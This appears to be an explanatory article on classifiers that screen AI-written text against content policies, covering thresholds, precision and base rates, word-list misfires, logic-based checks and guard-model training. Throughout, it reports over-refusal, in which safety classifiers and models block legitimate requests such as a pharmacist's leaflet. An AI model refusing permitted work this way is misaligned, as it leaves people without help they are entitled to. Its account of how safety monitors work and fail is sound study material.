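# Classifiers that check AI-written text against ethics and content policies: design, thresholds and the cost of false alarms

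## What does a policy classifier for AI-written text do, and how are its errors counted?

A policy classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to break a policy, a set of written rules on what a text may contain. AI companies run them on the requests people send to chatbots and on the chatbots' answers. Platforms and publishers run them on drafts before publication. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the text, replaces it or holds it back. The policies usually cover hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and help with crime. For the most capable models, they also cover work that could contribute to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A policy classifier scores a text's content, unlike an AI-authorship detector, which estimates whether a person or a machine wrote it.

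Policy classifiers range from simple word lists to guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained or prompted to check the requests sent to another model and the answers it gives. All of them let through some texts that break the policy and flag some legitimate ones. A flagged legitimate text is called a false positive, or false alarm. Companies and researchers publish figures for both kinds of error, but two figures with nearly the same name can measure quite different things.

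### From request to action

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet on which common medicines are dangerous in overdose. The request is legitimate, but it shares much of its vocabulary with requests that a self-harm policy forbids. After the model writes a draft, a classifier takes the request and the draft as input and returns a score. If the score is below a set threshold, the pharmacist gets the leaflet. Otherwise the system flags the text and does something else, most simply returning a stock refusal in place of the draft.

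Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, put this sequence into symbols. A model receives a prompt x and produces an answer y. The classifier returns t(x, y), its estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. The system shows y if t(x, y) is below a threshold τ and returns a refusal otherwise. Blocking a safe answer causes a loss of λ to the user, showing an unsafe one causes a loss of 1 to society, and blocking an unsafe one causes no loss. The expected loss is therefore (1 − t)λ from blocking an answer and t from showing it, though the loss from showing it must be weighed against the answer's usefulness. If all answers are equally useful, the system does worst on those with scores close to the threshold, where wrong blocks and wrong passes are most likely.

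Deployed systems are messier than this. Some return many scores at once: Iris Content Guard, an open guard model that Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, built for reviewing logged conversations, gives 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and by default flags a text if any of them reaches 0.5. Microsoft grades each category as safe, low, medium or high instead. (Whether a score of 0.9 really means a 90% chance of a violation is a question of calibration, and often it does not.)

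A flag is also separate from the action that follows it. Microsoft lets customers run some of its optional classifiers in "annotate" mode, which reports the flag without blocking anything, or in "filter" mode, which blocks the flagged content. In its chat apps, Anthropic responds to many flags on its Claude Fable models with a fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the same flag produces a plain refusal for a developer who uses the programming interface and has not set up a fallback. OpenAI holds some answers on biology and cybersecurity for an extra automated check, then releases or withholds them. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.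 Where a team only reviews logs afterward, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and does not affect the pharmacist.

### Where a refusal can arise

If the pharmacist does get a refusal, it may have come from any of three places.

A classifier can screen a request and block it before the model writes anything. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, offers this as a "pre-call check" and points out that it saves money because a blocked request never reaches the model. Anthropic runs its checks on everything the model takes in, including stored memory, search results and attached files, so a block can come from words the user never typed.

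Models are trained to decline certain requests, and they can do so without a classifier. An exercise in Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has students ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, and warns them that the model may decline because of its training, even if the content filter would have allowed the joke.

Finally, a screen on the output can block a draft that the model did not refuse to write. It can act after the draft is complete or partway through. Stopping partway leaves the user with a fragment, which Anthropic tells developers to discard in *Refusals and fallback*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that scores the answer alongside the request, because some answers look harmless without the question. For agents, AI systems that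 operate other software, Microsoft also checks what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back.

Over-refusal means declining legitimate requests, whichever part of the system does it. Whoever has to fix the problem needs to know which part was responsible, because raising a classifier's threshold does nothing about a refusal that the model learned in training. Developers can recognise a classifier's refusal on Anthropic's interface because it carries a machine-readable marker and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The company warns that benign work can trigger both categories. The layers do not fail independently. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that request screens mostly catch what the model would have declined anyway, so a second layer adds less protection than its own test score suggests.

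All three places exist only where a company guards its own model. The other main setting is a platform or publisher that checks drafts before they appear. The text has already been written, perhaps by someone else's model, so the publisher can only screen the finished version under its own policy. OpenAI supports developers in this position by returning moderation scores for the input and the output along with the generated text. The model writes as usual, and the developer is expected to check the scores before showing anything to a user. A reply in *New feature*, a thread on the company's developer forum, describes the purpose as helping developers enforce their own policies and decide what to display once a score passes a threshold they have chosen. The pharmacist's leaflet could therefore pass every check at the AI company and still be held back by the health website that was going to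 publish it.

### Four outcomes and five measures

Every text that a classifier checks falls into one of four categories. The counts below are for an invented stream of 1,000,000 texts, of which 1,000 break the policy. The classifier misses 5% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate texts.

| | Text breaks the policy | Text is legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 (correct flags) | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,940 |
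| Not flagged | 50 (misses) | 989,010 (correct passes) | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that the classifier flags: 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%.
- The miss rate is the share of violating texts that it fails to flag: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Many papers report the complement, 95%, under the name recall.
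- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really break the policy: 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%.
- The base rate is the share of all texts that break the policy: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all texts that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 10,940 out of 1,000,000, or about 1.1%.

People often take a false-positive rate of 1% to mean that 1% of flags are wrong. In this stream about 91% of them are.

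If the false-positive rate falls to 0.05% and nothing else changes, the classifier still catches 950 violations but flags only about 500 legitimate texts. Precision rises to about 66%, so roughly one flag in three is still a false alarm.

The cause is that violations are rare. The odds that a randomly chosen text breaks the policy are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the share of violations flagged divided by the share of legitimate texts flagged. If the classifier flags 95% of violations and 1% of legitimate texts, the multiplier is 95, so the odds after a flag are 95 to 999, or about 1 to 10. If it flags only 0.05% of legitimate texts, the multiplier is 1,900 and the odds are a little under 2 to 1. Catching more violations barely raises precision. In the first case, a classifier that missed none would have a precision of 9.1%, up from 8.7%. For flags to be right more often than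 wrong, the false-positive rate has to fall below about 0.095%, close to the base rate of 0.1%.

The same classifier can therefore look excellent or terrible depending on the stream of text it checks. With the miss rate held at 5%, its precision is as follows.

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.5% |
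| 1% | 49% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 16% |

The bottom rows are realistic. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those messages are not policy violations, but a classifier still has to find them, and the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI compared the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

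### What happens on real traffic

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, provide an unusually direct look at precision outside the laboratory. They ran seven guard models, three of them their own, on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that Polish users had sent to language models, with no filtering beforehand. Two annotators then judged each text that any of the models had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. They judged each model against its own policy, so that a model did not lose points for enforcing different rules. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

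| Guard model | Flagged, of 3,000 | Rightly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B v1.1 | 89 | 67 | 22 | 75% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 | 67% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 8% |

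The Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models are multilingual, so their poor results may be partly specific to Polish, and the winning models' developers ran the comparison. Still, it shows that a guard model's flags can be wrong nine times in ten, even when judged by its own rules. Violations were also fairly common in this sample, making up at least 2.5% of prompts under Bielik Guard's policy. If a smaller share of prompts broke the rules, each of these precision figures would be lower.

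Precision leaves out misses, and nobody counted them here because the annotators saw only texts that some model had flagged. In the table, versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the smaller Bielik Guard apply the same policy, but version 1.0 correctly flagged 74 prompts and version 1.1 only 66, so version 1.1 must have missed at least eight violations. Its better precision may well be worth those extra misses.

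Test sets give different results, mostly because their makers fill them with violations. Gadzi Język, an extreme case, is a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts, 97% of which concern crime. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) calculated in *Baszta* that a classifier that marked every input as crime would score 0.91 out of 1 on this set by micro F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall. When they tuned their own classifier's thresholds on the set, which has too few legitimate texts to reveal false positives, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

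Rates calculated over legitimate texts alone, or over violating texts alone, carry over better from one stream to another, and can be used to calculate precision for any assumed base rate. On *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, PolyGuard-8B was among the better balanced, with a miss rate of 9.58% and a false-positive rate of 9.11% on prompts. In the stream of a million texts above, that would mean about 900 correct flags and 91,000 false ones, a precision of 1%. Iris Content Guard catches 93.2% of harmful answers when its threshold is set to flag at most 5% of safe ones, which would give a precision just under 2% in the same stream. Both models may still be useful to a team that applies them to a stream with far more violations, or uses them only to sort a reading queue. But a 5% false-positive rate would be hard to defend in a system that blocks text automatically and receives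 mostly innocent writing.

These rates may not hold for a given service, because the legitimate texts it receives may be easier or harder to classify than those in the benchmark. Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. The labels are also judgements, so whether a flag counts as a false positive can depend on who labels the text. Ovalle and colleagues had a panel of language models label much of their training data. In a comparison with the majority view of three human annotators, the panel agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of answers.

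### Flag rate and false-positive rate

The flag rate is the easiest figure for companies to measure because it requires no labels. Cunningham and colleagues scored a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and reported a flag rate of 0.05%, defined as the proportion of queries refused. The first version of the system had a rate of 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work for a general audience, instead describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is a false-positive rate.

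Mistaking a flag rate for a false-positive rate does little harm when violations are rare and the reader needs only an upper bound. False positives are a subset of flags, so a flag rate of 0.05% then means a false-positive rate of about 0.05% at most. But a low false-positive rate does not imply an equally low flag rate. In the worked example, the classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% had a flag rate of 0.145%, almost three times as high, because it also flagged 950 real violations. Precision can't be worked out from a flag rate alone either, since 500 flags in a million queries could all be correct or all be mistakes. Wróbel and colleagues use "FPR" in a similarly loose way, for false alarms as a share of all 3,000 prompts, while the standard definition divides by the legitimate prompts only. The two figures are nearly equal in their results because the sample contains so few violations.

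It also matters whether errors are counted per message or per person. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per message, someone who sends 1,000 legitimate messages a year can expect one false alarm every two years. At 1%, they can expect ten a year. False alarms are not spread evenly across users, as these figures assume. Anthropic tells people who do routine cybersecurity work on its Fable models to expect high fallback rates, and it does not recommend those models for professional biology research. An average over all traffic therefore describes few of the people the classifier affects.

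## What can word lists and fixed rules catch, and why do they misfire?

The simplest policy classifiers check every text against a list of words, patterns or conditions written by a person, without using a trained model. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe blocklists and pattern rules as perfectly repeatable and nearly free to run, but unable to catch anything their patterns do not literally contain. These rules also flag legitimate texts that happen to contain the patterns. Both errors occur because the rules test a text's wording, while most policies concern its meaning.

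### How the rules work

The most basic blocklist uses exact matching, which splits a text into words and compares each one with the list. If the list contains "overdose", the program flags a pharmacist's leaflet that uses the word but passes a message that says "overdosed", because that is a different string. Substring matching looks for the listed letters even inside longer words. The entry "overdose" then also catches "overdoses" and "overdosed", but short entries turn up in harmless words. Forum filters that replaced "ass" with "butt" notoriously turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

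A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `\boverdos(e|es|ed|ing)\b` matches four forms of the word. The `\b` at each end requires a word boundary, so `\bass\b` does not match "classic". Patterns can also describe text by its shape, such as 16 digits in a row or a number followed by "year-old".

A weighted list flags a text for its total score rather than for a single word. Suppose "overdose" counts for 2 points, "lethal" for 3 and "poison helpline" for −2, and the threshold is 4. A leaflet containing all three scores 3 and passes. Without the helpline it scores 5, and the program flags it. Anyone can trace that result to particular words, which is much harder with a trained model. But each term has the same weight in every context, so "never lethal" and "always lethal" score the same. If the program counts every occurrence, long texts also collect more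 points than short ones.

Some policies require certain wording instead of forbidding it. A publisher might require every article about investing to include the sentence "You may lose the money you invest", and a program can flag any article that lacks it. An article warning that "your savings could disappear" fails this check, while one that quotes the required sentence in order to mock it passes. Flagging the first article is a false alarm if the policy only asks for a clear warning, but it is correct if the policy prescribes the exact sentence.

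### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. People have called such mistaken blocks the Scunthorpe problem ever since. The filter worked as written, but it only matched letters and did not account for what the word meant.

Matching only whole words would stop a filter from blocking "Scunthorpe", but it doesn't help when a listed word also has an innocent meaning. In 2006 a man in Manchester found that a filter had blocked his emails to the local council about a planning application because they contained the word "erection". In 2018 the website of Publix, an American grocery chain, refused the phrase "summa cum laude" on a cake. The customer explained the problem in the special instructions but received a cake reading "Summa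 --- Laude". Advertisers who block keywords keep their ads off legitimate news stories in the same way.

Operators can add exceptions, but usually only after someone has run into the error. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter matched words by sound. The town then added the name to a list of permitted words. Writers who can't change the filter may change their text. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said it would rename Shub-Niggurath, a god in the Cthulhu Mythos, to "Shub-Gorath" in its upcoming products. It said a primary reason was that automatic filters were flagging the name as containing a racial slur.

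### When machine learning behaves like a word list

AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch, uses machine learning. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested how well it accounts for context. They set up private streams and turned on all the filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, while other bots recorded which ones appeared in the chat and which AutoMod held back.

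| Dataset | Hateful comments flagged | Benign comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (posts from Twitter) | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 94% of the hateful comments in the Implicit Hate Corpus. On DynaHate, it flagged hateful and benign comments at the same rate, so a flagged comment was no more likely to be hateful than an unflagged one.

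To find out what triggered Twitch's AutoMod, Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful comments that it had missed and checked that none contained a slur. They then replaced the name of the group under attack with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod removed all 110. Twitch forbids hateful slurs, so those removals were correct, but the original comments were also hateful.

They also tested benign uses of 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. One was a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically. Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of sensitive words when the intent is clear, yet AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the stricter setting raised the share of hateful comments caught only from 6.31%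 to 6.42%. Because the benign sentences were designed to be difficult, 89.5% is not the false-positive rate for ordinary chat. The 16% in the table may be closer, although the datasets behind it also contain far more contentious speech than most streams.

An outside audit can't establish how AutoMod works internally, but some of the blocking probably comes from a real blocklist. Some messages, most of them containing specific slurs, disappeared before AutoMod processed them. Such a list protects groups unevenly. When the auditors turned off the filter for race, ethnicity and religion, this early blocking accounted for 37.4% of the hate the system caught against Black people, but only 6.1% against Jewish people and 8.6% against Muslims. The auditors attribute the gap to the list's coverage of one notorious slur.

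The label "machine learning" is therefore weak evidence that a tool can take context into account. Some other commercial moderation services react to a group's name alone. A buyer can run both of the auditors' tests on any product without access to its code.

### The AI Dungeon filter

An early dispute over filtering machine-written fiction involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude. Players type what their character does, and a language model, then OpenAI's, writes what happens next. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), Latitude first offered an optional safe mode that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that it improved the erotic writing because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. Latitude also experimented for a time with a filter that replaced the word "rape" with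 "respect".

In spring 2021 OpenAI found through monitoring that some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked the game's developer, Latitude, to act immediately. Latitude later explained in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and the fantasy violence common in adventure games, so it built its own. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, the company turned the filter on as a test on 26 April without telling players.

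Some text adventure players complained that they could no longer mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that the game's filter flagged one player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swear word appeared. In another of that player's stories, the filter blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of scenes that the filter should have caught but didn't.

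The filter may not have been purely a word list. Techdirt's *Game Developer Deals With Sexual Content Generated By Users* (2021) calls it a blocklist, while Latitude referred at the time to a "model" that flagged content and later to a "simple filter". Still, the errors are what one would expect from a program that checks for signs of childhood and signs of sex but not for how they are related.

AI Dungeon's moderation system automatically banned some players by mistake, and staff read private stories that it had flagged. Some of the offending text had come from the AI, whose training data included unsafe material, so players were losing access over passages they had not written. AI Dungeon says it ended manual review in August 2021. That month, Latitude also agreed with OpenAI to send requests caught by OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them, an early example of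 a fallback. Techdirt noted that players whose requests were rerouted would get slower responses but more freedom in their stories. AI Dungeon no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories and limits only what the AI may generate.

### Testing a draft against formal logic

Formal-logic tools apply fixed rules to the claims a text makes, whatever words it uses. Most developers who want to enforce a written policy put it in a language model's prompt, according to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026). A logic-based tool instead translates the policy into formal rules once, then tests each draft against them.

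Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells such a tool under the name Automated Reasoning checks, as part of the safeguards for its Bedrock AI service. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models convert it into variables and if-then rules. An example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave once they have worked more than 12 months:

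(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

When a chatbot drafts an answer, several language models independently translate the question and the answer into values for these variables. If too few of them agree, the tool reports that the text is ambiguous. Otherwise a solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the translation with the rules. The rule above gives these results:

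| Facts in the question | Draft answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | "You are eligible" | Valid: the rules imply it |
| Full-time, 18 months | "You are not eligible" | Invalid: the rules contradict it |
| Full-time, 8 months | "You are not eligible" | Satisfiable: the rules allow it but do not imply it |

The last result may surprise anyone who has read the handbook. Most people would take "if you have worked more than 12 months" to mean "only if", but the formal rule doesn't cover people who have worked 12 months or less, so the customer has to add a second rule for them. AWS announced automated help with improving policies in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

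Solvers are most useful when several conditions interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot wrongly answers that this isn't enough. The visit costs $35.75 with the standard 40% senior discount, but the visitor can also buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using the credit cuts the discount to 25% but lowers the total to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

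AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* promises "mathematically verifiable explanations" for why accurate statements are correct. The guarantee applies only to the solver's step. Language models translate the text for the solver, and AWS acknowledges that they can translate it incorrectly.

The product's launch announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claimed "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues published results that vary widely with the measure used. In one test, the strictest version wrongly approved only 10 of 558 invalid answers, but it also approved only 169 of 1,131 valid ones (14.9%). Its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%, while it scored 99.4% on soundness, their main measure. Soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker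 that approved nothing would score 100%.

They accepted this trade-off deliberately, because a wrong approval can be costly in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. But a publisher that held back every draft the tool did not approve would, at these rates, hold back 85% of the correct ones. (Their paper calls a wrong approval a "false positive", the reverse of the term's meaning in content moderation.)

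The method also checks only what the variables record. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the result may be "valid" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks work only on complete responses in US English, and they report findings without blocking anything. They are poorly suited to a policy against hateful or cruel writing. If a customer defined a variable called isHateful, the language models doing the translation would make the whole judgement and the logic would add almost nothing. AWS advises against policies that need the translation step to interpret a value.

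Even a statement that passes a logic check can mislead. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) start from the premise that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will rise by 10%, but readers would conclude that other countries might be affected. They base their argument on research into human reasoning and did not measure how often working systems make this mistake.

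### Where rules remain the better choice

Rules work best when the policy is about wording, format or numbers. Code can tell exactly whether an article contains a prescribed disclosure or exceeds a word limit. The same text always gets the same result, and an editor can see which rule produced it. AWS tells customers to check password requirements with ordinary code instead of its Automated Reasoning feature, because the answer depends on individual characters.

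When a policy requires both calculation and judgement, a system can handle the two separately. Mazza and Levi use ordinary code for counts and numerical thresholds, and small language models for narrow questions about meaning. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) takes a similar approach to confidentiality agreements. Language models answer questions about individual clauses, and formal rules then determine whether the contract complies with company policy.

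A blocklist also works well when almost every appearance of a string is a violation, as with a web address known to spread malware or the name of a witness a court has barred a publisher from identifying. If the witness has a common name, a match should send the draft to an editor instead of blocking it, since the text may be about someone else.

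## How is a classifier trained or prompted to apply a written policy?

Developers either train a model on texts that people have labelled under the policy, or give the policy to a language model and ask whether a text complies. Many current systems do both. The aim is to draw distinctions that a blocklist can't, such as whether a writer is using a slur or reporting that someone else used it.

Suppose a local newspaper uses an AI system to draft a report about a councillor whose party suspended him for calling a resident a racial slur. The draft prints the slur in full, attributes it to the councillor and quotes the party's condemnation. The draft may or may not break a policy against hate, depending on the policy's rule about quotation, and a classifier can apply that rule only if its training or prompt conveys it.

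### From a policy to labelled examples

Developers usually start by dividing the policy into categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, uses five: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories have subcategories, including ones for permitted content. Under hate, H2 covers threats and calls for violence, H1 covers derogatory stereotypes, and H0.b covers hate speech in context, such as a quotation that the writer comments on. The policy permits H0.b, so the councillor story should count as legitimate.

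People then label texts under these categories. If the instructions are vague, labellers rely on their own judgement and the model learns from inconsistent examples. OpenAI regularly discussed texts its labellers and auditors had disagreed on, and used these discussions to make the instructions more concrete. The subcategories also reduced disagreement.

Violations are so rare that it is hard to find enough of them to label. Only 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps choose what people label next. Each batch mixed random texts with texts the model scored highly and texts it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. In an experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way broke the policy, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

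Bad labelling is also hard to notice when violations are rare, because a labeller who misses every violation will still agree with an auditor on nearly every text. OpenAI therefore audited each category separately, on samples chosen to contain likely violations. It also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Auditors checked some of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, people relabelled all the texts where the prediction and label differed.

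### One score per category

OpenAI's 2022 classifier is a small GPT model in which the final layer, which normally scores every possible next word, is replaced by eight small networks called heads. Each head scores the text for one category: the five main ones, plus sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. Training adjusts the model to bring these scores closer to the human labels.

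A classifier trained on labelled texts has to infer the rules, without being given the policy, from what the unsafe texts have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It can easily infer the wrong rule. The training data for one such model included 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", 17 of them hateful, which may be why the model could flag the phrase alone as hate. It also gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets. Earlier versions confidently classified the words "black women." as hateful.

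OpenAI responded with 69,000 synthetic examples, many built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people and as safe if it was, say, a black blanket. For hate, these examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic then raised the score to 0.843.

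For the councillor story, the hate head returns a single score. The score will probably be low if the training data included many news reports that quoted slurs and were labelled H0.b. But if nearly every training text with that slur was abusive, the model may have learned to treat the word itself as a violation, and the score could be 0.8 or more. The exemption in the written policy has no effect unless enough labelled examples reflect it. The newspaper can't tell from the score whether attributing the quote affected it. It can raise the threshold for hate, which lets through more real abuse, or ask whoever runs the classifier to add more news reports to the training data and retrain.

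### Guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe"

Meta's first guard model, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), receives written guidelines in its prompt, along with the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, and the required format for the answer. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.

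Although the verdict is a word, a program can still get a score from it. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate a number called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the calculation for their own guard model, using only the logits z of the two possible verdicts:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

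The score depends only on the gap between the logits. If "unsafe" has a logit of 2.0 and "safe" has 1.2, the score is 0.69, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags the text and one with a threshold of 0.7 does not.

Meta trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the 13,997 prompts and answers that its in-house experts had labelled. To make the model follow the guidelines in its prompt instead of memorising one policy, the team sometimes deleted the category that a text violated from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". This worked to some extent. On OpenAI's public test set from 2022, which follows a different policy, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own guidelines, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. It scored 0.847 with the names of OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples of each. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856.

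Later guard models use far more data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 1.19 million examples. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", these models can label a text "controversial". To create that label, the developers trained stricter and looser models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe texts, and marked a text as controversial when the two kinds of model disagreed. Operators can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot queries, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety benchmark, it scored higher in strict mode (91.4%) than in loose mode (76.0%). The more accurate mode depends on the benchmark because the two have different standards for what counts as unsafe.

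*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a smaller guard model that takes the text along with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. It calculates the score from the logits of "yes" and "no", using the same formula. An operator can therefore change the policy by changing the question.

How well do such models adapt to someone else's policy? Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested several on posts from the social network Bluesky, which they had labelled by hand under its rules. They compared two guard models with the general-purpose models from which their developers had built them. These are the results for 1,000 random posts:

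| Model | Policy in the prompt | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 9% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 4 (general) | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 30% | 83% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 7% | 96% |
| Mistral (general) | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 22% | 88% |

Only 2.7% of these posts were unsafe, so the recall figures are based on fewer than 30 posts, and many of the posts included images. Still, the specialised models did worse than the general ones. Training on a fixed policy seems to have made Llama Guard harder to steer. Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept changing policies, yet it flagged a third of ordinary posts. It was trained on short questions, so it may handle a 3,000-word policy poorly.

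Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, blame part of the trouble on training a model to produce a single verdict word. The model can do well in training by picking up on a few telltale phrases and ignoring everything else. When they revealed a prompt to several guard models a little at a time, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it to another position could reverse the result. Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, masks parts of the text and measures how well a model can reconstruct them on the assumption that the text is unsafe, then on the assumption that it is safe:

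score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does. Every word contributes to the score. LLaDA-Guard flagged fewer harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

The councillor story shows why the guidelines need as much attention as the model. Llama Guard's original category for violence and hate includes statements that "contain slurs", with no exception for quotation. Taken literally, that policy covers the story, so "unsafe" would be the correct verdict under a rule that no newspaper would want. The newspaper could add an exception for news reports, but the Bluesky results suggest that it should check whether the edit changes any verdicts. With a model like Shieldstral, it could replace "Does this text contain a slur?" with "Does the writer use a slur to insult someone?", which would change the correct answer for this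 story from yes to no.

### Training examples written from the policy

Developers can have a language model write training examples from the policy instead of searching real traffic for rare violations. Anthropic did this for the first version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. It wrote a "constitution" that listed classes of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then helped generate prompts and answers for every class, and Anthropic varied their language and style before training the classifiers on them. To limit false alarms, Anthropic added a fixed set of harmless queries written by a contractor.

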